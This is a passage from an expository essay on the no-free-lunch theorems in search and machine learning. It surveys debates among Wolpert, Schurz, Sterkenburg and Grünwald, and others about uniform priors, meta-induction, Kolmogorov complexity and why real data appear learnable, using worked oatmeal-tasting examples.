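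Methods can also tie when the weighting is not uniform. Suppose each kind of oatmeal independently has a 10% chance of being tasty. The labelling with no tasty kinds then has a weight of about 0.43, and the one with all eight tasty has a weight of 0.00000001, but every method still has the same chance of success, as Wolpert and Macready observed for weightings of this type. Igel and Toussaint later showed that methods tie under a weighting exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other have equal weight. Weightings that favour functions with short descriptions fail this condition, and Streeter showed that methods can perform differently under them.

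### Differences that survive the average

Two methods with equal averages can still differ in how badly each can lose to the other. In the table of boxes, the order A, B, C beats the order C, A, B on three functions, by one box each time. The order C, A, B wins on only two, but on "C only" it wins by two boxes. So A, B, C can lose by two boxes but never wins by two. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction, and they prove with a small example of their own that such distinctions exist. They do not know how common these are, but they show that two methods whose evaluated points never overlap cannot have one.

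In this case at least, a person worried about bad surprises cannot use this advantage to pick a best method, because the preferences run in a circle. The order C, A, B has the advantage over A, B, C; B, C, A has exactly the same advantage over C, A, B; and A, B, C has it over B, C, A.

The rule against revisiting points also matters. If a coin is hidden in one of three boxes, a person who remembers which boxes are empty opens two on average, while a person who forgets and picks at random every time opens three. In *Beyond No Free Lunch*, Marshall and Hinton (2009) attribute the difference to revisiting, which breaks the closure on which the theorem depends. Wolpert and Macready left revisits out because a program can avoid them by keeping a record of the points it has visited.

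Self-play is a more interesting exception. A program plays practice games against itself to choose a strategy, called its champion, which then faces a real opponent. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready proved that some ways of practising are better than others on average over all possible games. The theorem for search does not apply here because it requires the score to depend only on the values found during the search. A champion's score also depends on replies the program never tried during practice, since the opponent can choose the most damaging one.

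Two testing plans can perform differently even in a game with two openings and two possible replies to each. Each of the four combinations is a win or a loss, so there are 16 possible games, and the program can test two combinations before the match. Suppose it tests both replies to the first opening, plays that opening if it wins against both, and otherwise plays the second. This gives it an unbeatable opening in 7 of the 16 games. If it instead tests one reply to each opening and plays one that won, it has an unbeatable opening in only 6. Wins are equally likely in the tests under both plans, as the theorem for search requires, but the first plan's tests give more useful information.

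Wolpert and Macready argue that once a single reply has shown an opening to be worse than a known alternative, testing further replies to it is wasteful, so a plan that skips those tests beats one that makes them. They add that this exception does not extend to ordinary biological evolution. Species also evolve against one another, but evolution does not select a champion and then score it against its worst possible opponent. The original theorem still applies as long as the same combination of strategies and population sizes never recurs, which they consider a reasonable approximation.

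### Continuous spaces

Many optimisation problems involve continuous quantities, such as the angle of a wing, and researchers disagree about whether the theorem extends to them. A continuous interval has infinitely many points, and there is no obvious way to give equal weight to every function on it. Instead of equal weights, researchers usually use a random function, which assigns probabilities to the possible values at any finite set of points.

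In the conference paper *Continuous lunches are free!* (2007), Auger and Teytaud proved that when the points to be searched form an endless list (1, 2, 3 and so on), the natural extension of the theorem fails but a weaker form holds. For continuous spaces, they concluded that the theorem does not hold at all, a result they developed further in *Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms* (2010).

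Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, replied that the failure comes from stating the theorem in terms of probability. They restated it as a symmetry of sets. Given any two methods and any function, the function can be shuffled so that the second method produces the same values on the shuffled function as the first does on the original. Under some technical conditions, this gives a probability-free version of the theorem for closed sets of functions on infinite spaces.

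Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015), in *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum*, help to explain the disagreement. They found a gap in Auger and Teytaud's proof, although they accept the result, and they give two random functions on the interval from 0 to 1 for which all methods do perform equally well. In the first, the value at each point is drawn independently from the same distribution. In the second, a single random number is the value at every point, so no point is better than another.

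Auger and Teytaud's assumptions exclude both examples. They require the random function to be measurable, which roughly means regular enough to have a well-defined average over any interval. Independent values at every point would violate this requirement. The average over even the shortest interval would combine infinitely many independent draws, so the randomness would cancel out, and the function would have to equal its expected value almost everywhere. Alabert and colleagues prove that, for measurable random functions with finite variance, methods tie only if the function is essentially constant.

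They also show that the two sides use different definitions. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each point has the value 0 or 1, except for one special point, where 0 has a probability of 2/3. Every function remains possible, so the set of functions is closed and has the symmetry that Rowe and colleagues describe. But a method looking for a 1 should not start at the special point. Symmetry of the set therefore does not guarantee equal average performance, which also depends on how probable each function is. Rowe and colleagues would probably not object, since they say their subject is the symmetry itself and not its applications. The version with probabilities is the relevant one for someone choosing a method to set the angle of a wing, and under it some methods can be better than others for any plausible model of the wing.

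## The uniform average over tasks

The theorems for learning and search weight every task equally. This is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral to someone with no idea which tasks will come up. It makes the cases a learner has seen independent of those it has not.

In the example of the person who eats oatmeal on three mornings, giving each of the eight histories a weight of 1/8 is the same as supposing that a fair coin decides whether each bowl is tasty. After two tasty bowls, only TTT and TTN remain, and they have equal weight, so the third bowl is tasty with probability 1/2. Over a longer run of mornings, the probability would still be 1/2 after a hundred tasty bowls in a row, or a hundred bad ones. In a 1995 analysis that Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on, Rao and colleagues call this weighting "the definition of a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

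Under the uniform weighting, testing candidate rules on fresh data doesn't help. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a statistician who picks random functions that fit the training data until one also passes a check on some held-out cases. That function is still no better than chance on all the other cases, because the correct answers are like independent coin tosses, and matching a few more of them gives no information about the rest.

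The uniform weighting also makes someone who knows nothing about oatmeal very confident about some predictions. Over 1,000 mornings, it gives a probability of about 99.9% that between 450 and 550 bowls will be tasty. A tiny change in the weights can also overturn its predictions. Suppose the person moves one millionth of the total weight to the history in which every bowl is tasty. Each tasty morning halves the total weight of the coin-toss histories that still fit, but doesn't change the weight of the all-tasty history. After 20 tasty mornings the two weights are about equal, and after 30 the person is more than 99.9% sure that the next bowl will be tasty. If the same millionth had gone to a history with 30 tasty bowls followed by only bad ones, the person would be just as sure that the next bowl will be bad.

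### Equal weight on what?

"Uniform" has no meaning until we specify what gets equal weight. In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared two measures. One gives equal weight to every history. The other gives equal weight to every possible number of tasty mornings, then divides that weight equally among the histories with that number.

| Tasty mornings | Histories | Weight of each, counting histories | Weight of each, counting tasty mornings |
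|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | TTT | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | TTN, TNT, NTT | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | TNN, NTN, NNT | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | NNN | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After two tasty bowls, the first measure gives a probability of 1/2 that the third is tasty. Under the second, TTT has three times the weight of TTN, so the probability is 3/4. In general, after k tasty bowls in n mornings, the second measure gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next is tasty, which is Laplace's rule of succession. Using this measure is equivalent to assuming that all mornings share a single unknown chance of a tasty bowl, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Early bowls are evidence about the shared chance, and therefore about later bowls.

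Under the first measure, the learner that predicts "same as yesterday" and the one that predicts "different from yesterday" both average 1.5 mistakes over the eight histories. Under the second, the "same as yesterday" learner does better, averaging about 1.17 mistakes to the other's 1.83. Carnap rejected the first measure because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote him, it amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

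Search methods, however, still perform equally well on average under Carnap's second measure, because it gives equal weight to functions that are shuffles of each other, which is the condition in Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Among the eight kinds of oatmeal, a person who has found several tasty kinds can expect more of them, but every untasted kind is equally likely to be tasty, so it doesn't matter which one they try next. They can learn from data as long as the kinds resemble one another in some way, but to choose where to look, they need some kinds to be more alike than others.

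Carnap's second measure is not neutral either, because it depends on which words we use. Following Goodman, call a bowl "grasty" if it is served on one of the first two mornings and is tasty, or is served on the third and is not tasty. If we give equal weight to each possible number of grasty mornings, then after two grasty bowls the probability of a third is 3/4, so the probability that the third bowl is tasty is only 1/4. The measure that counts histories is the only weighting that stays the same however we swap "tasty" and "not tasty" on individual mornings. This is a real kind of neutrality, and probably the best argument for calling the uniform average impartial. But this neutrality also makes the third bowl as likely to be tasty as grasty, so we learn nothing about it from the first two.

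### Wolpert's defence

Wolpert (2021) argues in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that the theorems are statements about totals, which are the same for every learner whatever the real weighting of tasks is. He calls it a "category error" to read into them a belief that the real weighting is uniform.

As with search, it is not enough for a critic to point out that the real weighting is not uniform. Both uses of the spare millionth make it non-uniform, but they favour opposite predictions. Some weightings even make a standard method do worse than chance. In the earlier oatmeal example, if all the weight goes to the labellings with four tasty kinds, cross-validation does worse than coin-tossing and its opposite does better. Wolpert shows that such weightings also exist for other methods and their opposites.

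The tie also survives an average over weightings instead of tasks, as it did for search, and Wolpert's proof is short. Let π be any weighting of the eight histories, and let E(f) be a learner's error on history f. Its expected error under π is Σ π(f)E(f). Now average this over all possible weightings, counting them equally. By symmetry, no history can receive more weight on average than any other, so each receives 1/8, and

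average over π of Σ π(f)E(f) = Σ (average of π(f)) × E(f) = (1/8) Σ E(f).

The last expression is the uniform average, which is the same for every learner. If one learner beats another under some weightings, it must lose by a corresponding amount under the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Wolpert's 1996 conclusion that uniform weightings are therefore "the average case (!)" and not a pathological one, and that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true weighting favours it.

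A good track record does not discharge this burden. Wolpert imagines two professors who design search methods for each problem they meet. Professor Smith's methods have usually beaten Professor Jones's. Predicting that Smith will go on winning is itself an act of learning, and by the theorem for learning it has no advantage, under the uniform average, over predicting that their fortunes will reverse. (He declines to discuss what this implies for tenure decisions.)

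### The same assumption one level up

The middle step of the derivation replaces the whole range of weightings with their average, which is the uniform weighting. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, therefore calls Wolpert's new theorem a second-order version of the old assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same objection. In a footnote they cite, Wolpert answers that a critic who thinks some weightings more likely than others has only moved the question up a level, where the same mathematical result holds. But it holds there only if we again weight everything at the new level equally.

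Schurz's illustration is less convincing than his conclusion. He takes a single yes/no event, treats every probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and finds that the event has an expected probability of 1/2. This is correct for one event, but if several mornings share the same p, the same assumption is Carnap's second measure, and after two tasty bowls it gives a probability of 3/4 that the next is tasty. Wolpert gets 1/2 because he averages over every weighting of the complete histories, including the vast majority in which the mornings do not share a p. Restricting the average to weightings with a shared p would give a different answer, and the mathematics does not determine which average to take.

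The same ambiguity affects learning from earlier tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues prove what they call a meta-no-free-lunch result, which is that if every sequence of tasks counts equally, even complete knowledge of all past tasks gives no information about the next one. Suppose instead that every task is drawn from one unknown weighting of the 256 oatmeal labellings, and that all such weightings count equally, as in Wolpert's average. If the first task turns out to be "never tasty", that labelling's expected weight rises to 2/257, while each of the others falls to 1/257. If the first six bowls of the second task are also bad, the four labellings that fit have weights in the ratio 2:1:1:1, so each remaining bowl is bad with probability 3/5. Wolpert's average over weightings therefore rules out learning within the first task, but not learning from one task to the next. The two assumptions correspond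 to Carnap's two measures, with tasks in place of bowls.

Wolpert is right that nobody can prove one learner better than another without an assumption. This requires only that some weighting of tasks favours each learner, not an average over tasks. The stronger claim that all learners are *equally good* does need the uniform weighting at some level. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find both claims in Wolpert's writings. In 1992 he said that we cannot rule out a patternless universe in advance, and in 1996 that there are no distinctions between learners in advance. They think that he needs to justify the second claim, and that his critics were wrong to accept the burden of proof by insisting that the real world is regular. The critics may well be right about the world, and Wolpert himself agrees that the weighting of real tasks is not uniform. It seems fairest to expect a reason both from anyone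 who claims a method will do well and from anyone who claims that all methods will do equally well.

Wolpert gives one empirical argument for counting patterns. Statistical physics assigns equal weight to every microscopic arrangement of a system with a given energy, and thousands of experiments agree with its predictions. In a large collection of magnetic atoms that can each point up or down, equal weight on arrangements makes a nearly even split overwhelmingly likely, whereas Carnap's second measure would make every split equally likely. Schurz replies that he never advocated the second measure, and that physics concerns objective chances, while a prior is a rational degree of belief before any evidence. Wolpert's argument also assumes that past experiments are a guide to future ones, but under the uniform weighting over histories they are not.

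### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the debate has misdescribed the methods people use. The theorems concern *data-only* learners, which take only data as input and always contain an inductive bias for which one can demand a justification. Many standard methods are *model-dependent* and produce nothing until the user supplies a model. The bias then comes from the user, so the fair test of the method is whether it makes good use of whatever model it receives.

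The simplest case is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the labelling in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the model contains k labellings and the n examples are independent draws from one source, the chosen labelling's expected error exceeds that of the best labelling in the model by at most √(ln k / 2n). If the person gives the method 1,000 tastings and the eight labellings in which taste depends on at most one feature, this limit is 3.2 percentage points. The limit holds whatever makes oatmeal tasty, but its usefulness depends entirely on the model, as the table shows for three possible truths when all kinds of bowl are equally common.

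| Which bowls are tasty | Lowest error in the model | Limit on the method's expected error |
|---|---|---|
| The hot ones | 0% | 3.2% |
| The hot and bright ones | 25% | 28.2% |
| Those with an odd number of the features hot, bright and reeking | 50% | 53.2% |

In the last row, the method keeps its guarantee but is useless, because every labelling in the model is right exactly half the time. A method that picked the labelling with the *most* mistakes would do equally well there, but in the first row it would be wrong about almost every bowl. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore defend the standard method relative to what the user supplies, as they do cross-validation. A Bayesian method has the same kind of justification, because someone whose prior expresses their beliefs must expect the Bayesian prediction to be the best available.

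This view draws on philosophers who think induction is local. Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one, the uniformity of nature. Only the first claim is plausible. Someone predicting what their oatmeal will be like relies on beliefs about temperature and taste, someone predicting the tides relies on quite different beliefs, and neither needs to weight all possible tasks.

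But local assumptions also need support, which usually comes from earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads to a regress, which soon goes beyond machine learning and returns to Hume's problem. Samir Okasha finds a regress less troubling than one enormous untestable assumption, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think that settles the matter. They also acknowledge that the guarantee requires examples drawn independently from one source, which already assumes a good deal of regularity.

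The division between method and model is also much less clear for deep neural networks. A large network can represent practically any function, so as a model it rules out almost nothing. Its bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find particular solutions among the billions that fit the data. A guarantee relative to all the functions the network can represent therefore explains little about why it predicts well.

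### Meta-induction

Schurz wants a justification that doesn't depend on the model. His approach, *meta-induction*, applies induction to predictors instead of events. Each morning, every predictor in a fixed pool announces a probability that the bowl will be tasty. The meta-inductivist sees these announcements and everyone's past record, then announces its own probability. The error is the distance between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the bowl is tasty and 0 if it isn't.

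The obvious strategy is to copy whoever has the best record so far. Wolpert explains that this often works because a predictor with a large lead has usually been ahead for a long time, but Schurz notes that it does not always work. Suppose one predictor always says "tasty", another always says "not tasty", and the meta-inductivist copies the first whenever they are tied. The bowls alternate, starting with a bad one. On the first morning, the meta-inductivist says "tasty" and is wrong. The second predictor now leads, so the meta-inductivist switches to "not tasty", but the next bowl is good and it is wrong again. The predictors are then tied, and the cycle repeats. The meta-inductivist is always wrong, even though each predictor it copies is right half the time.

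The remedy is to average the predictions, giving more weight to predictors that have done better. In one standard version, from a 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, each predictor's weight shrinks exponentially with its accumulated error. If there are k predictors and the meta-inductivist knows the number of mornings n in advance, the average error exceeds that of the best predictor in the pool by at most √(ln k / (2n)). With ten predictors, this bound is 3.4 percentage points over 1,000 mornings and about a third of a point over 100,000. The bound holds for any sequence of bowls, even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the predictions, and requires no weighting of tasks.

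Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, addresses the apparent conflict between Wolpert's theorem and the optimality of meta-induction. Over all 2^1000 possible histories, the meta-inductivist and every predictor in the pool average exactly 500 points of error. In nearly all of those histories nobody does much better than chance, so there is little to gain from following the best predictor. If the sequence of mornings is endless, the histories in which meta-induction permanently outperforms inferior methods together have probability zero under the uniform weighting. But there are uncountably many such histories, and Schurz points out that they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction can succeed, and he sees no reason to exclude them in advance.

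Wolpert accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem. He classifies the guarantee as a head-to-head distinction, like the one between two orders of opening boxes. Over 1,000 mornings, the meta-inductivist can lose to any of the ten predictors by at most 34 points. If one predictor is always right and another is always wrong, the meta-inductivist beats the second by at least 966. Conventional Bayesian decision theory does not count this asymmetry, because it ranks methods by expected error, and their expected errors are equal under the uniform weighting. Someone who wants to limit the worst possible shortfall instead has a reason to choose meta-induction. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to make decisions without probabilities, which no theorem about learning can settle.

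Wolpert's other objection is that, for any meta-inductive method, some weighting makes its opposite succeed while the method itself fails. Schurz agrees, but replies that his guarantee covers only *accessible* predictors, meaning those whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. Once the opposite method joins this pool, the meta-inductivist's success rate catches up with it wherever it is the best. This reply works, but if every accessible predictor does badly, the guarantee ensures only that the meta-inductivist will do nearly as well as the best of them. Wolpert adds that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them, so a guarantee for someone who adjusts the weights every day is of little use to them.

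Schurz relies on experience to get from here to ordinary induction. Predictors that extend past patterns have done better so far than their rivals, so a meta-inductivist now gives them most of the weight. The argument avoids Hume's circularity because the case for following successful predictors is mathematical. However, it supports a policy over many predictions and gives no probability for the next outcome. The predictors with the best record may fail next time, and the guarantee would still hold as long as the meta-inductivist's total error stayed close to that of the best in the pool. Ebtekar and colleagues borrow Schurz's idea of accessibility but return to weights, using a form of simplicity prior that favors predictors a short program can produce from the information already available.

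## Regularity in the tasks the world sets

Wolpert and his critics agree that real tasks do not follow the uniform average. To be more precise, we need to measure how much pattern a task has, usually by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs a given object. With ten yes/no features there are 1,024 kinds of oatmeal, so a labelling is a string of 1,024 bits, with 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. A very short program can print the labelling "tasty exactly when hot". For a labelling with no pattern, the shortest program essentially contains all 1,024 bits and prints them.

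### How few tasks have a pattern

Almost all labellings are of the patternless kind, because there aren't enough short programs to go round. A program that shortens a string of n bits by at least k bits has a length of n − k or less. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) such programs, and each prints at most one string. Out of all 2^n strings, the share that any program can shorten by k bits is therefore at most

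2^(n−k+1) / 2^n = 2^(1−k).

For k = 20 this is 2^(−19), or one in 524,288. So almost no labelling can be compressed by even 20 of its 1,024 bits, which is less than 2%. If the program for "tasty exactly when hot" is 200 bits long, it saves 824 bits, and fewer than one labelling in 10^247 can be compressed that much.

Complexity depends on the language, since a language could be designed with a one-symbol command for any labelling we like. The choice of language changes which labellings are simple, but not how many. A more practical difficulty is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. We can prove that a string is simple by finding a short program that prints it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the string is complex.

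The count also shows how little a learner need lose on other tasks by specialising. Suppose it predicts every unseen bowl correctly on one labelling in 524,288. The theorem for learning implies that its average error on the others must be worse than chance, but only slightly, at about 50.0001%. These losses can be spread over so many patternless tasks that nobody would notice them.

### Compressing real data

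Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data sets are highly structured and that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of structure. They begin with their own no free lunch theorem, which is based on compression instead of averaging.

A classifier that outputs probabilities can serve as a code for the labels. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, spends about log₂(1/p) bits on a label to which the classifier gave probability p. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 0.015 bits for 0.99 and 6.6 bits for 0.01. Anyone who has the inputs, the classifier and the code can recover every label, so the complexity of the labels is at most the length of the code plus the length of the classifier. If the labels are uniformly random, however, the counting argument says that hardly any compression is possible.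 It follows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n.

Here CE(p) is the classifier's average loss in bits per label, C is the number of classes, K(p) is the classifier's complexity, n is the number of examples and c is a constant that depends on the language. Guessing gives a loss of log₂ C. With two classes, a million random labels and a classifier of 100,000 bits, the loss is almost certainly at least 0.9 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing.

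Unlike the Wolpert–Schaffer theorem, which is about unseen cases, this theorem is about fitting the labels in the data. It rules out a good fit to a large set of random labels by a *small* classifier, so if a small classifier fits a large data set well, the labels were not random. The theorem does not rule out memorisation by very large networks, which can memorise random labels.

Goldblum and colleagues ran this reverse test on several public data tables and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They first made all classes in the tables equally common, so that guessing the most frequent label could not save space. They then counted everything needed to recover the labels: the encoded labels, the network's compressed parameters and about 2.5 kilobytes of program. For most of the tables and both image collections, the total was well below the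 size of a plain list of labels. A plain list for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes about 20.8 kilobytes. If the labels were random, the chance of saving even one kilobyte would be less than one in 10^2,400.

They also compressed two whole data sets with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, before and after shuffling the contents at random.

| Data set | Compressed size | Compressed size after shuffling |
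|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (recorded speech) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

The shuffled versions are larger, so much of the saving comes from the order of the contents. These figures are less relevant to the theorem for learning than the label experiments, because the text of the reviews would compress just as well if the star ratings were random.

The most surprising experiment applies image networks to tables of data. A convolutional network is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Goldblum and colleagues took tables for problems such as predicting flight delays or clicks, made each column into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting pictures. The networks predicted well even though the arrangement of the columns had no meaning.

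They explain this with a guarantee like the earlier one for choosing among k candidates, but with the length of the classifier's program in place of the logarithm of k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases exceeds the training error by at most √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where K is that length in bits. For a classifier of 8,000 bits and a million examples, the limit is 5.3 percentage points at 99% confidence. In the experiments, such limits came close to the measured test error. The guarantee holds for any task, including a patternless one, so the evidence about the world is the low training error that short classifiers achieved.

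Goldblum and colleagues think it is a mistake to cite the no free lunch theorems, as people often do, as a reason to choose a specialised learner for each problem. They combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The small network alone scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 69.8% on ImageNet, a much bigger collection, while the large one scored 72.0% and 81.1%. The combination scored 93.9% and 81.1%, although on CIFAR-100 it was about three points worse than the small network alone. One learner can therefore do well on both small and large data sets, at least when the data are photographs.

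### Where the models' bias comes from

Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences. They listed the sequences produced by short formulas built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, a model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to a sequence as the shortest formula for it grew longer. This bias toward simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of the model than in the smallest.

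GPT-3 had already read a great deal of text, so it could have learned this bias. The researchers therefore tested untrained copies of its predecessor, GPT-2, with random parameters. On sequences of ten symbols, even these produced repetitive patterns more often than chance would. But the effect was tiny on longer sequences. In samples of 100 symbols, average complexity was 98.36 for uniformly random sequences, about 98.0 for untrained models, and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. With 100,000 samples per model, the difference of 0.36 is statistically beyond doubt, but nearly all of the preference for simple sequences came from training.

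These models are now old, and researchers have since mostly looked for the mechanism. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues as one indication that deep networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions. They also describe a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. Trying settings at random until one fits the data would therefore tend to produce a relatively simple function. Jacot (2026) relates a measure of the size of a network's parameters to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. The result depends on some assumptions, and it is unclear whether ordinary training keeps the measure small.

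Other researchers have tried to give networks the bias through training. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the output of random programs so that it would approximate an ideal predictor that weights programs by their length, and Cowsik and colleagues (2026) let the program generator evolve along with the network. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the synthetic data can't fully explain why such networks succeed on new inputs, so some of the bias must have been there before training.

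Their main disagreement with Goldblum and colleagues is philosophical. They ask what the low complexity is relative to, and why we should expect it. Justifying that expectation by the past success of simple learners would be circular, as Hume argued about induction. Their own simplicity prior measures a program's length relative to the information a predictor already has. For someone with a copy of the play, "Text of Hamlet" completely describes a very long string. In their example with the numbers 0 to 18, a program can easily settle on "return the input unchanged" after seeing only that 4 maps to 4, but nobody could single out the rival formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) before seeing all three observations, at 4, 8 and 11.

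They prove that an ideal predictor with this bias can lose to a rival by no more than the extra information about the data in the rival's program, plus a constant. A rival that wins by 100 bits must, in effect, have had roughly 100 bits of the answers in advance. No computer can run the ideal predictor, and every available predictor could do badly without violating the guarantee. So the result is a good answer to "relative to what?", but it doesn't explain why simple predictions should succeed in the world at all.

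### Physical reasons for regularity

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look for that reason in physics. An arbitrary rule for deciding whether a million-pixel greyscale picture shows a cat would need a separate probability for each of the 256^1,000,000 possible pictures. Yet networks with a few million parameters or fewer classify such pictures well, so the rules we care about must be extremely unusual.

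They describe a source of data by how surprising each observation would be, −ln p, which plays the role that energy plays in physics. Suppose a microphone records the air pressure at 1,000 moments. If the surprise is an arbitrary function of the pressures, no finite list of numbers describes it. Three assumptions borrowed from physics change this dramatically:

| Assumptions | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
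| Low order: only single pressures and products of two matter | 501,501 |
| Also locality: only neighbouring moments interact | 2,000 |
| Also symmetry: the same rule holds at every moment | 3 |

The formulas for energy in physics are usually polynomials of degree 2 to 4. One reason is that a low-degree polynomial approximates most smooth functions well near a given point. Another is that higher-degree terms tend to become negligible when we observe only large-scale quantities.

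Many complicated observations also come from a chain of simple steps. In principle, the 32 parameters of the standard model of particle physics determine how probable every possible picture of a galaxy is, because they govern the process that turned hydrogen into galaxies. Lin and colleagues extend this argument to things people make. Artists' drawings of kittens vary widely, but they can come from the short instruction "draw a cute kitten" and the modest amount that artists know about cats.

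They caution that the simple formula generally becomes messy if we observe only some of the variables in a simple system, or a scrambled version of them. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) add that simple formulas in physics don't obviously explain why networks succeed at recognising dogs, and that the functions image networks compute are probably quite complicated.

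They prefer direct evidence from the data. They discuss work by Levi and Oz, who measured how pixels vary together in collections of handwritten digits, clothing and photographs. The strengths of the main patterns of variation fall off as a power of their rank in much the same way in every collection, whereas independent random pixels give patterns of equal strength. Ruderman and Bialek had found a similar power law in the 1990s in photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. This is good evidence that very different images share a kind of regularity. However, it concerns the images and not their labels, and we can infer little from it about tables or text.

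The appeal to physics still faces Hume's problem of induction, since we know from experience that the laws of nature are local and symmetric. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption behind the no free lunch theorems "absurd" for real situations, because the world is plainly structured. They acknowledge Hume's objection and assume a preference for simple theories, which they describe as assuming only that there is *some* structure, without saying which type. But as the average over weightings showed, the existence of structure alone favours no method. Their argument depends on the much more specific assumption that short programs describe the structure.

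### Selected, encrypted and hostile tasks

The evidence from data sets also has a selection problem. People seldom collect thousands of examples and pay for labels unless they already expect the inputs to predict the labels. Airlines record departure times alongside delays because they think departure times matter. People labelled the photographs in the image collections, so those labels follow a rule that a human brain can compute from the picture. A table of phone numbers and their owners' birthdays would be as real as a table of flight delays, but nobody would make it a benchmark. Batterman and Woodward mention a further selection within data sets, where most training images are unambiguous and few fall between a cat and a dog, which makes learning easier.

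The compression results are therefore evidence about tasks that someone thought worth giving to a learner, which is the right population for a person choosing a method for another task of that sort. They are much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has screened, such as predicting who will recover from a new disease when no one knows whether any recorded symptom is relevant. Goldblum and colleagues describe some of their experiments as proof of concept and accept that mathematics cannot prove facts about the distribution of real data sets.

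Even if every task the world sets had a short program, some could still be unlearnable. Suppose oatmeal has 40 features, and a kind of bowl is tasty when encrypting its description, using a standard cipher and a secret 128-bit key, gives a result whose first bit is 1. The cipher and key take perhaps a few thousand bits to write down, while a list of the labels for every kind of bowl takes about a trillion. By Kolmogorov's measure, the task is extremely simple. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible learner will predict untasted bowls better than a coin toss, even after a million tastings. Lin and colleagues note that cryptographers aim for patterns that look random.

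Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. About 150 tastings would almost always provide enough information to identify the key by trying all 2^128 possibilities, but at a billion billion keys per second that search would take about ten trillion years. Compression tests cannot detect this kind of regularity either, so they would class the task as patternless. The claim that low complexity makes learning possible therefore has to be limited to regularities that a learner can find with the computation it has. Goldblum and colleagues partly recognise this when they say that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, do too little computation per input to carry out many simple algorithms.

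An opponent who knows the learner can defeat it without a cipher. Alternating bad and good bowls, as in the history NTN, is one of the simplest sequences, and it makes the "same as yesterday" learner wrong every morning. In general, the opponent can run the learner's program and serve the opposite of whatever it predicts, which takes only a few more instructions than the learner itself. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly point out that any computable predictor can fall arbitrarily far behind a rival that takes about as long to run. Adding the rival to a pool of predictors helps against that rival, but the enlarged pool is also a predictor and has an opponent of its own.

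In 2002, Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved a related result for search, which they called the "almost no free lunch" theorem. For any search method and any function it handles well, there are other functions, hardly more complex, on which it almost certainly fails to find the best point in a reasonable time. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose there are 60 yes/no features, and so about 10^18 kinds of oatmeal, and the method quickly finds a 10 on a simple function with scores up to 10. If it makes a million evaluations, there is some point that it has less than a one in a trillion chance of evaluating. If the score at that point is changed to 11, the method gets the same values as before unless it evaluates that point, so it almost certainly misses the new maximum. Describing the new function takes only 60 extra bits for the point's location, plus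 a fixed instruction to set its score to 11.

This shows that even a good search method can't be reliable on *all* simple functions, but it doesn't mean that all methods perform equally well. The method in the example still finds a 10, and in most applications missing an 11 would hardly matter. It would matter a great deal if the hidden point were a rare catastrophic fault that the search was meant to find.

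We also can't dismiss the altered functions just because each is slightly more complex than the original. If every extra bit halves a function's weight, 60 extra bits make each of them about 10^18 times lighter, but there are also about 10^18 possible positions for the hidden point. Together they weigh about as much as the original function, apart from a constant factor for the extra instruction. But over this whole family, every method must evaluate half of the points on average to find the hidden maximum. This slows all methods equally, so it doesn't cancel the advantage that one of them has on the original function.

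## Intelligence measured over all computable tasks

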